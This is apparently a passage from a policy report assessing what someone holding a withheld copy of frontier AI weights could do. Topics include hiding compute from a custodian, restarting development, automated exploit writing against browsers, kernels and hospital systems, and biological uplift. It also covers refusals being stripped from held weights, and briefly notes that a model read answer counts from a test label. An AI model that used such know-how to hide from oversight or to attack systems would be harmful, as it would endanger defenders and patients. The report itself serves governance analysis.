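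All these base models were recent, though, so none of the cases shows what post-training could do for a base that was three or five years old. It would probably do less, because a base model's general knowledge comes mostly from pre-training, and newer bases pack more into fewer active weights. V4.1-Flash's developers report that its base roughly equals that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a third of the total weights and a quarter of the active ones. Each year, the holder of an old copy would be starting post-training from a base that was further behind. The evidence doesn't support a specific number of years, but I think one or two rounds of targeted improvement look realistic for a competent team, while permanent parity with developers who keep building new bases does not. Under a halt, there would be no new bases to compete with.

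### Ord's argument about heavy inference

The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) gives a reason to worry less about weights. Models do better on hard problems when they produce more text before answering, which takes more inference. Ord considers a future in which pre-training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while the inference spent on each task grows a hundredfold. Stealing weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which he says was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the total bill at anything like the scale on which companies use leading models.

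Ord offers a rule of thumb for the trade-off, with both quantities counted in factors of ten:

effective scale = pre-training + 0.7 × inference

Each factor of ten in inference is worth 0.7 factors of ten in pre-training, so a hundredfold increase in inference is worth about 25 times as much pre-training. By the same rule, if newer models were effectively ten times larger, an ageing copy would need roughly 27 times as much inference to keep up. Ord warns that many methods stop helping beyond some point, so an old copy can't keep up this way indefinitely.

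Ord's conclusion depends heavily on the scale of use, and whoever holds a withheld copy doesn't need to serve millions of customers. Amazon reports that Ergo completes one of its software tasks for $1.41 on average. A hundred times as much inference would cost $141, and ten thousand times as much about $14,000, which a government would happily pay for one important intrusion. Ord notes in discussing regulation that someone could multiply inference enormously for a few important tasks. Extra inference also helps most where answers are easy to check, which again favours hacking.

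A harmful task may take longer than Amazon's tasks, which averaged 14 minutes. Z.ai also tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym with a six-hour limit. A model writing 115 tokens per second for six hours would produce about 2.5 million tokens, which would cost $7.50 at Ergo's price of $3 per million. Reading files and earlier results would add to the cost, and the cost per successful exploit is higher because most attempts fail. Still, a holder who can afford a server can pay for many attempts.

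Prices for a given level of performance are also falling, which weakens the argument further, although less than it first appears. Franzen (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash costs $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak and twice that at peak hours. DeepSeek decided to phase out its larger V4-Pro and move its users to V4.1-Flash at the lower rates (DeepSeek, 2026). Part of the saving comes from the new design, which uses 16 billion active weights per token, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). A withheld copy of V4-Pro would still need all 49 billion. Its holder would benefit from cheaper chips, better serving software and compression, but couldn't get the savings of a new design without training a new model.

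Ord's comparison also assumes that the thief could have trained an equivalent model instead. A large laboratory could, so for it the weights are worth roughly what it would have spent on training. A lone employee with one server could not, and neither could a state whose large data centres the custodian supervises. The copy gives them a model they could not have trained in secret.

GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, another version of the paper, concludes more cautiously that heavy inference would "somewhat lower" the importance of securing weights. This seems right for large-scale use, because a holder with few chips could run fewer copies of the model at once and couldn't quickly replace thousands of workers or attack thousands of targets. Ord's other scenario supports the opposite conclusion. If developers spend the extra inference during training, as they do in reinforcement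 learning, the benefits end up in the weights, and anyone who keeps the file keeps them too. Much of the capability of GLM-5.3 and its contemporaries comes from this kind of training.

### What hidden clusters of different sizes could do

The table below compares five hidden clusters, from a single old server to 10,000 current chips. An "attempt" is a six-hour job that writes 2.5 million tokens. A "practice round" is the 100 billion tokens of reinforcement learning from the earlier example. The final time column shows how long each cluster would take to repeat V4.1-Flash's pre-training.

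| Hidden cluster | Attempts per day | Time to write a practice round | Time to repeat pre-training | Most ambitious realistic use (all estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One older server, 4 accelerators | 46 (from measured speed) | 2.4 years (from measured speed) | over 200 years (estimate) | Single tasks |
| One current server, 8 chips | 90 (estimate) | 1.2 years (estimate) | 19 years (estimate) | A small sustained campaign; light fine-tuning |
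| Nine servers, 72 chips | 830 (estimate) | 7 weeks (estimate) | 2 years (estimate) | A larger campaign; full fine-tuning |
| 512 chips | 5,900 (estimate) | 1 week (estimate) | 16 weeks (estimate) | Repeated post-training; small-scale AI research |
| 10,000 chips | 115,000 (estimate) | 8 hours (estimate) | 6 days (estimate) | Serious AI research; new base models |

The first row's writing speed comes from the test of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD accelerators. The other rows assume the same speed per chip, which is cautious because current chips are considerably faster. But a model with as many active weights as Ergo would manage about a quarter as many attempts on the same hardware, and the table leaves out the time spent reading. For pre-training, the table assumes each current chip sustains 9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed. Any entry could be wrong by a factor of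 several, but the rows are far enough apart that their order would probably stay the same.

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) supports the 512-chip row. The pre-training budget for A.X K2, a South Korean model with 688 billion weights, assumed about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. At the table's speed, this is about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, close to what DeepSeek-V3 took. A project of this size could therefore produce a large model without a copy of the withheld weights, although not one that matches the frontier.

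The first server makes the biggest practical difference. A single current server could make about 33,000 attempts in a year, which is plenty for an attacker with a list of targets. It would draw about 14 kilowatts, which costs about $35 a day at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Additional servers mostly allow more attempts at once, until the holder has enough memory for full fine-tuning.

The operations further down the table are harder to keep secret, partly because of the power they use. With cooling, 10,000 chips would draw perhaps 20 megawatts, which might help a custodian detect them. If the holder only runs the model, it can reduce this problem by spreading the chips across several sites, since, as Ord notes, inference is easier to distribute than training. Nine servers in nine office buildings could carry out a hacking campaign together, but they would be much worse at training, which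 requires chips to exchange large amounts of data continuously.

### What a copy adds to renewed development

A former developer could resume training from the copy, use it as a research assistant, or have it write training data for a successor model. How much each use helps depends on how many chips the developer has and what the developer could do without the copy.

Most obviously, a copy of the weights saves repeating the original training run. Suppose the withheld model took a hundred times as much computing power to train as V4.1-Flash, or 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is a guess but a reasonable one for a leading closed model. Under the table's assumptions, retraining it would take about 30 years on 512 chips, a year and a half on 10,000 chips, or eight weeks on 100,000 chips. The copy is therefore most valuable to a small secret project. A state that openly abandoned an agreement and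 took back its largest data centres would save only a couple of months of chip time, plus any time it would have lost to failed training runs.

Better methods reduce the saving over time. Amazon estimates that Ergo's base model learns to predict documents 5.9 times as efficiently as the base model of Kimi K2, released in July 2025, and code 19.6 times as efficiently. If a team improved on the methods behind its own withheld model by as much, the year and a half on 10,000 chips would shrink to between one and three months. Amazon made this comparison itself, and gains in text prediction don't correspond exactly to gains in task performance. The gains also came from 17 months of open competition, and research would presumably move more slowly under a halt.

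Experiments are a separate limit on building a better base model, because each one needs chips. Amazon trained a series of smaller models to predict how its largest one would turn out, and did research on architecture, training methods and data before the main run. A copy of an old model can't replace these trials, though it could write the code for them, suggest which to run and analyse the results.

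Suppose a ten-month project is five months of writing code and five months of waiting for experiments. An assistant that makes the coding five times faster shortens the project to six months, and even one that writes all the code instantly can't shorten it to less than five. The assistant itself would take up few chips at first. At the speeds AMD's accelerators reached in the test, 32 of them could serve about 500 simultaneous sessions of a model like V4-Flash. A team with 512 chips would run short of computing power for experiments long before it ran short of assistants to propose them.

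The copy could contribute more directly by producing training data. Ord describes a cycle in which developers let a model think at length, train it to give the better answers straight away, and then repeat the process with the improved model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go this way. In each cycle it played 25,000 games against itself, using a search through possible moves, and then trained on the results. The rules of Go determine who has won, and software tests can check code in a similar way. There is no equally quick check on whether a research idea was good, so it is uncertain how much the cycle would improve a general model.

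A hidden model should be compared with the best model the team could lawfully download. In Amazon's tables, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 57.5 on FrontierML, a benchmark of machine-learning work, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model listed, scores 29.6. A hidden copy of Opus 5.5 would therefore currently be a much better research assistant than anything freely available. But GPT-5.5, one of the strongest closed models when it appeared in April 2026, scored only 6.4. A laboratory that hid GPT-5.5 that month would have done better by December to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, at least for this kind of work. If a general halt had begun in April, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro would not have been available.

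## Cyber experiments: what older models can still attack

Breaking into a computer usually requires a flaw in its software and an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. A withheld copy of a model could look for flaws and write exploits for years, because the file doesn't change. But the software it would attack will change, and defenders can deal with some flaws much more easily than others.

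Some flaws have been in widely used programs for years without anyone noticing. Defenders can reduce the stock of these flaws by searching with an equal or better model and fixing what it finds. Other flaws become known when a software maker publishes a fix, because attackers can work out from it what was wrong. Any machine that hasn't installed the fix is then open to attack. New fixes appear all the time, so attackers keep learning of new flaws. Security researchers call the time between a fix's publication and its installation the patch gap. A better model helps defenders find flaws, but somebody still has to install the fixes.

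### Clearing out the stock in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published one of the most detailed accounts of reducing a stock of security bugs. In 2025 it fixed 20 to 30 a month. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected partners, found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, meaning that ordinary use, such as opening a web page, could trigger them. Two bugs in the sample Mozilla published were 15 and 20 years old.

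Mythos Preview doesn't account for the whole jump. Outsiders reported 41 of April's bugs, and Mozilla found others with older methods and other models. Mozilla had also built a much better system for running models on its code. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (2026), by Anthropic's Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 bugs in two weeks, but these differences make that figure hard to compare with the 271. The increase is still clear, and the results needed little sorting. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead counted fewer than 15 false alarms in total.

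Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work on a single flaw that automated tools had missed. If models can find everything an expert can, defenders can find and fix those flaws without months of expert work. Holley also argued that the number of flaws is finite, because people designed Firefox so that other people could understand it. He acknowledged a risk that code written by AI may become too complicated for people to follow.

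Firefox still had undiscovered flaws in November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that this newer model, which OpenAI offers to approved security testers, found 81 more flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. Several generations of frontier models had already searched the same code. Holley may be right that the total is finite, but each stronger model has so far found flaws that weaker ones missed.

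For a withheld copy, the relevant stock of flaws is smaller, because it includes only those that this particular model can find. The custodian has the same weights and can search first, but someone who keeps searching with the withheld copy could still find flaws the custodian missed, because two searches with the same model don't always succeed on the same flaws. In a later Anthropic test, Mythos Preview had 50 tries at crashing Firefox's JavaScript engine through each of 18 flaws. It succeeded every time on only seven of them, even though it had been shown the fixes.

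Most software also gets less attention than Firefox. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared what AI systems can do with a decade of public vulnerability records. Counting only flaws whose age was known, reports of severe ones that had gone unnoticed for a decade or more came in at six to eleven times the 2025 monthly rate between July and October 2026, and the records showed no sign that the supply was running out. Repairs are a bigger problem. Independent firms confirmed about nine in ten of the Mythos Preview findings they assessed, so most of these reports are worth acting on. But by November, outside maintainers had fixed only 25% of the 1,871 reports that Anthropic sent after a firm had reviewed them, and 5% of the 3,216 it sent directly. Some of those reports were recent, so the rates may rise. Mozilla had more than 100 people contributing code to its effort, which a volunteer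 project can't match.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, still has many exploitable flaws. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote exploits for 166 with the same research tool. These are OpenAI's own figures. A copy of GPT-6 Cyber hidden today would find far more flaws to exploit in Linux than in Firefox, at least until the maintainers fix them.

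### From a published fix to a working exploit

Turning a fix into an exploit used to take skilled people weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix for the flaw it used. In June 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues) tested how much faster Anthropic's models could turn fixes into exploits.

The experiment used 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs supplied by websites. Each model received the changed code, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the engine with and without the fix. It had no internet access and none of Mozilla's private notes. First it had to crash the version without the fix but not the fixed one. Then it had to write an exploit that read a secret from a file the engine shouldn't have been able to reach, again only on the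 version without the fix. Each model had three tries at each stage, and software checked the results.

Mythos Preview caused the right crash for 14 of the 18 flaws and built exploits for eight. Opus 4.8, the strongest of Anthropic's publicly available models in the test, used 11 of the flaws to crash the engine but exploited only two. Opus 4.6 exploited one. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Fixes appeared in Mozilla's public code a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users.

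The Windows test was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. The researchers chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026. To succeed, an exploit had to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. Opus 4.8 triggered crashes with 15 of the flaws and came close to an exploit several times, but never completed one. Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 18 and built eight full exploits for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's machines, and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

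The Windows flaws all became public after the training data of every model in the test had been collected, so the models didn't need to have seen a flaw before to exploit it. A withheld copy would always be in this position, attacking flaws that came to light after its training. But the flaws in the test were only months newer than the models, and nobody has tested a three-year-old frontier model on current fixes. New programming languages and protections might gradually defeat an older model.

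### The difference one generation makes

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out about two months apart. In March, Ben Asher and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox. It succeeded only twice, with some of the browser's protections switched off, and the effort cost about $4,000. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits.

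One likely reason for such a sudden jump is that an exploit takes several steps, all of which have to work, so a moderate improvement at each step greatly raises the chance of completing it. Suppose there are six steps. A model that gets each one right 60% of the time would complete the exploit about 5% of the time, while one that gets each right 90% of the time would complete it 53% of the time. The crash results fit this pattern, since Opus 4.8 was not far behind Mythos Preview until the models had to complete the exploit.

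A custodian can't judge how dangerous a missing copy is from its age or general benchmark score alone. The custodian would have little reason to fear new browser exploits if the old holder had kept Opus 4.6, but good reason if it had kept Mythos Preview, released two months later. The custodian would need to know whether the missing model can develop such exploits, and further training might give that ability to a model that lacks it.

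Anthropic was measuring its own models, and a company may benefit if its strongest model looks exceptional. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* offers some outside support, concluding that Epoch's index of hacking benchmarks "unambiguously suggests" a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

### GLM-5.3 against six Firefox releases

Four months after the partners got Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model that had reached the same threshold, at least for browsers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were published but not yet shipped into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could have read files on a victim's computer if the victim only opened a web page.

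The test was more demanding than Anthropic's Firefox test in two ways. GLM-5.3 had to pick out the useful fixes from Mozilla's public code changes, whereas Anthropic's researchers gave their models one fix at a time. It also had to get past the whole browser's defences, including the sandbox, which isolates a compromised web page from the rest of the computer. According to Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox*, the model took 12 to 48 hours per release. Astera cautions that the researchers specially prepared the test environment, so the result doesn't mean that any user could repeat the attack.

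The published fixes weren't enough on their own for an attack. The Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) explains that every attack also used an unpublished flaw to escape the sandbox, and that the model rediscovered this flaw each time. Epoch AI told Mozilla, which fixed the flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Anyone attacking later versions would need another way to escape the sandbox. Reducing the stock of unpublished flaws can therefore also protect users during the patch gap, because an attack that needs two flaws fails if defenders have removed one of them.

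The same article reports that a similar attack on Chrome failed after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000. This shows that a model can be dangerous to one well-maintained browser and not to another, though a stronger model might succeed against Chrome.

Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison on Firefox flaws in which GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. That gap is smaller than the six-to-seven-month lag on Epoch AI's broader hacking index would suggest. For this particular skill, a withheld copy of Mythos Preview would have offered little by the autumn that GLM-5.3 didn't, unless a halt had prevented GLM-5.3's release.

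### How a long patch gap makes up for a weaker model

A simple calculation shows how a model's skill and the patch gap work together. At any moment, the number of flaws in a product that an attacker could exploit through published fixes is roughly:

usable flaws = fixes published per month × share the model can exploit × patch gap in months

The table uses an invented figure of ten relevant fixes per product each month. Its exploit rates come from Anthropic's Firefox test, and are 1 in 18 for Opus 4.6 and 8 in 18 for Mythos Preview. Real rates would vary by product.

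| Patch gap | Usable flaws with Opus 4.6 | Usable flaws with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 181 days | 3.3 | 26 |
| 2 years | 13 | 107 |

On these assumptions, the weaker model has slightly more opportunity to attack a product whose users take 181 days to install fixes than the stronger model has to attack one whose users take 19. But Opus 4.8 built no full exploits in the Windows test, and if its true success rate were zero, it would fail even against a machine that nobody ever updated.

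Android uses the Linux kernel, so a Linux fix has to pass to Android and then to the phone. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) collected 152 flaws that were publicly fixed in Linux over 33 months and gave them to an automated system that used only publicly available models. The system reproduced 38 of the flaws on Android and built working exploits for 17. The fixes for those 17 took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, and only three of the 17 flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins.

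Defenders' use of better models helps make an old copy obsolete, but it also gives that copy new targets. When a newer model finds an old flaw and the maker publishes a fix, an older model that could never have found the flaw may be able to work from the fix to exploit it on machines that haven't been updated. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 newly published vulnerability records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, although not every record comes with a usable fix and AI is not the only reason for the increase. Under a halt, new disclosures would probably slow once defenders had found most of the flaws that existing models could find, but programmers would keep introducing new ones.

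### No defenders in the test environment

No security team tried to stop the attacks in these experiments. Xiao and colleagues point out that a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Their Firefox test used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and their Windows exploits assumed that the attacker already had an account on the machine. The success rates therefore measure how well a model does one difficult part of an attack, and a real operation would succeed less often.

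Public records haven't shown the speed-up that the experiments suggest. The US government catalogues flaws that attackers have used. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws listed there within 90 days of being publicly recorded, and found that the median delay had stayed between two and five days every year since 2022. Public exploit code didn't appear any sooner in 2026 either. Defenders may have coped with the extra flaws, or attackers may not yet be using these systems widely or in ways that the catalogue captures. The records don't show which explanation is right.

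This is weak reassurance about a withheld copy, because its holder might use it a few times a year against carefully chosen targets, which would hardly affect a median. Criminals have used AI agents in real attacks, but those cases are weak evidence of how a state would use a model it was trying to hide. There is also little evidence about which defences would work. Lbath and colleagues reviewed 15 proposed defences and found that nobody had tested any against an attacker using a language model.

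### Browsers, industrial equipment and hospitals

An old copy of a model has the least time to attack a browser that is kept up to date. Firefox updates itself, and Mozilla has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. An exploit built from a fix stops working on a machine once the update is installed, so the holder of the copy would have to start again with each release. The holder could afford that at $1,000 an attempt, but the attempts would succeed only as long as the model could still break through the browser's defences. Mozilla's records suggest that those defences matter. Mythos Preview tried many times to escape the sandbox by a route that outside researchers had used in earlier years, and failed because Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block it.

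Such design changes protect users even before the next flaw is found, but they take time. Google has been moving Android to programming languages that prevent a common group of memory errors. According to Lbath and colleagues, those errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in the Android platform in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. If other software makers moved at that pace, a copy of the weights could become much less useful for attacking new products over five or six years, though older products would benefit much less.

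Industrial equipment is harder to protect. Its operators may have promised customers continuous service, and many can install updates only during fixed maintenance periods. It may also have many undiscovered flaws. Dragos, an industrial security company, put a frontier model on a mock power plant network and told it almost nothing. Help Net Security reports that the model found two unknown flaws in engineering software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment. The flaws exposed settings, which is far from causing a blackout, and nobody was defending the plant. But the software had received far less attention than Mozilla gave Firefox.

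Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that technical staff often have to test a fix before installing it to make sure it won't crash anything, and that many fixes require downtime. A hospital can't easily take its computers offline while it is treating patients. Its medical devices are even harder to fix, because often only the manufacturer can change their software. None of the studies measured patch gaps in hospitals specifically, but Verizon reported that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, and the paper *CyberBinGym* (2026) notes that even critical systems can go months or years without an available fix.

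When a manufacturer stops supporting a hospital device, the patch gap lasts until the hospital replaces the device. If an attacker could reach the device over a network, a copy of Mythos Preview could therefore remain useful against that hospital for many years after it stopped being useful against an up-to-date browser.

Recovering the copy wouldn't necessarily end the danger, either, because exploits are separate files that keep working on any machine that hasn't installed the fix. A holder could spend a year building exploits and then delete the weights. A custodian who searched only for weights would find nothing, and the hospital's old equipment would be just as easy to attack.

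## Biology trials and assessments: harm that does not depend on a lead

Help with making biological or chemical weapons is the clearest candidate for absolute danger. A newer model elsewhere doesn't make an older model's help less useful, so the danger lasts until defences such as vaccines and screening improve.

Those defences improve slowly. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which came unusually fast, took most of a year from the publication of the virus's genome to the first approvals. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Homeland Security News Wire cites a report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on such orders. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to use AI to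 speed up work on vaccines and medicines as well as to prevent misuse, so better models help defenders too. But people benefit only after clinical trials and manufacturing, which are necessary however good the model is.

How much danger a withheld copy adds depends on who holds it. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other governments mostly have to deter a state programme. A rogue employee or a thief gains from the copy if the model can make up for missing skill. A state already has skilled people, so it gains if the model makes them faster or lets them do something new.

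### Eight weeks in a laboratory with a chatbot

The best evidence on unskilled people comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

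Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three tasks at the core of the sequence. That difference is too small to show which group did better. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues afterwards combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and lower values, which would mean some harm. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the true figure were at the top of that range, about 15% of novices would finish instead of 6.6%.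 The people with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, so a small benefit seems more likely than none.

A withheld copy of a mid-2025 model would therefore probably help an untrained person modestly more than a search engine would. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the organisers supplied the equipment and materials and nobody had to join the separate tasks into a working project. Experts quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发 专家：知识门槛正在降低* put the cost of equipment and materials at tens of thousands of dollars.

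In other ways it was harder. Participants could work only in four-hour sessions, couldn't study at home, and had only four hours' training in using language models. Two in five participants with access to models never gave the models a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

What the result means for 2026 models is also unclear, and depends on why people failed. A better model could make a large difference if the advice was bad, but may not help much if people lacked practical skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. The reanalysis, by RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also shows that such advice became more accurate from mid-2025 to 2026.

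*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio and written by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that inexperience is a poor protection because the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the group without models succeeded at growing cells, a hands-on task that the researchers had expected novices to find difficult. Participants did much worse at a task that depended on choosing the right materials, where the models often chose the wrong ones. That suggests bad advice was a large part of the problem, but nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Even with accurate advice, a novice would still have to carry out the experiment successfully.

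Unchanged weights retain a model's mistakes as well as its skills. A copy of a mid-2025 model will keep recommending the wrong materials unless its holder retrains it, but a copy of a model from a year later may never have had this problem.

### What Mythos 5 could do for a well-funded team

Most of the evidence on experts comes from developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

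Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, while admitting that it's hard to be sure. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked for 16 hours with a specialist in language models. Three of the six pairs included an expert in plant disease, and two of the three pairs without one beat all three that had one. Graders estimated that plans of this kind would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Because there were only six pairs and all of them used the model, the exercise can't measure how much the model contributed. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect if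 the model had supplied the missing specialist knowledge.

Mythos 5 did less well in other assessments. Five teams of three used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. They reported moderate to high help at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model offered few original ideas and tended to continue with plans after detecting flaws in them. In chemistry, it couldn't solve the scale-up problems. Anthropic couldn't physically test the biological designs, so it doesn't know whether they would have worked.

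Many of these weaknesses would matter less to the most likely holders of a withheld copy. Anthropic notes that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes both scientific expertise and skill with language models. A former laboratory has plenty of people skilled with language models, and a state can hire scientists, who would also catch some of the model's mistakes. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, citing *The Guardian*, similarly quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London as saying that AI amplifies the expertise trained researchers already have.

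A state with good scientists and a weapons programme could make known weapons without any model. The copy would speed up its work and perhaps improve its chance of developing something new. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 probably offers both, but it is hard to judge how much the better chance matters when nobody knows how likely success was without the model.

Anthropic also acknowledges that a determined, highly capable state might well get hold of Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Someone holding a withheld copy would already be in that position. Even a copy of Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public, would be enough, because it has the same weights as Mythos 5 and its additional protections against biological misuse are classifiers that run alongside the model.

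Later assessments look similar. Anthropic judged, again with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged that the less capable Sonnet 5 gives only limited help to people without the necessary skills, but was unsure how much the model could speed up people who already have them.

### How the companies decide, and who checks

Anthropic doesn't rely on a single score to decide whether a model has crossed CB-2. It tests several versions of the model during training, and its specialists write up the results and circulate them internally. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the decision. Outsiders do much of the testing, but Anthropic alone decides what the results mean for the threshold. Deloitte assembled a panel of biological defence specialists, SecureBio helped develop several tests, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics provided unpublished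 data that couldn't have been in the training material.

OpenAI relies more on numbers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four biology tests with provisional thresholds for Critical, OpenAI's highest level of danger. Astra fell short on all four. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations would change the activity of a human protein, below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set three of the four thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds. It has already retired an older test, partly because some versions of the model could infer the number of correct answers from a label in the test software.

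These tests measure skills that might help in designing a new pathogen. Astra did better on the practical knowledge that a less ambitious attacker would need. It correctly answered 48% of questions about what had gone wrong in unpublished laboratory procedures, while the 80th percentile among 12 scientists with doctorates was 36%.

SecureBio's tests of Astra before its release, which included a version without refusals, give some independent support to OpenAI's account. Astra scored 57.8% on a set of virology questions, the highest SecureBio had seen. On two other sets of biology questions, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as Astra on one (66.5% against 65.9%) and better on the other (67.6% against 61.6%). By these measures, someone who had kept a copy of Sol would have been at little disadvantage after its successor's release.

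One of SecureBio's tests is an exception to the rule that biological danger doesn't depend on a lead. It examines whether a model can get dangerous sequences past DNA suppliers' screening. The version of Astra without refusals produced the first answer to get full marks, although expert reviewers doubted the answer's efficiency and reliability. Suppliers can change their screening and use newer models to look for its weaknesses, so an old copy might lose this ability, much as it loses its ability to attack an up-to-date browser.

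A company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding it below the threshold. It is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic published such an uncomfortable judgement about Mythos 5, and that outsiders also tested the model. But a custodian deciding how hard to search for a missing copy would be unwise to read "not crossed" as harmless, because Anthropic's own wording suggests that a well-resourced holder could do harm with it.

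### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that a model's refusals do not reliably persist once someone holds its weights. An assessment of a withheld copy should therefore start with what the model can do without refusals, then estimate how much further training could add to its capabilities.

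OpenAI tried to measure both in August 2025, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made a version of the model that no longer refused requests and trained it further to do as well as possible on biology tasks. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could improve the model but couldn't have trained one like it from scratch. That description fits some possible holders of a withheld copy fairly well, such as a former laboratory that had lost its large data centres to the custodian.

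The extra training raised the model's scores on many of the tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. But it still scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and o3 was itself below the level that OpenAI calls High. High means meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats, which makes it close to Anthropic's CB-1. On SecureBio's tests, the two models scored about the same. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model hadn't reached High.

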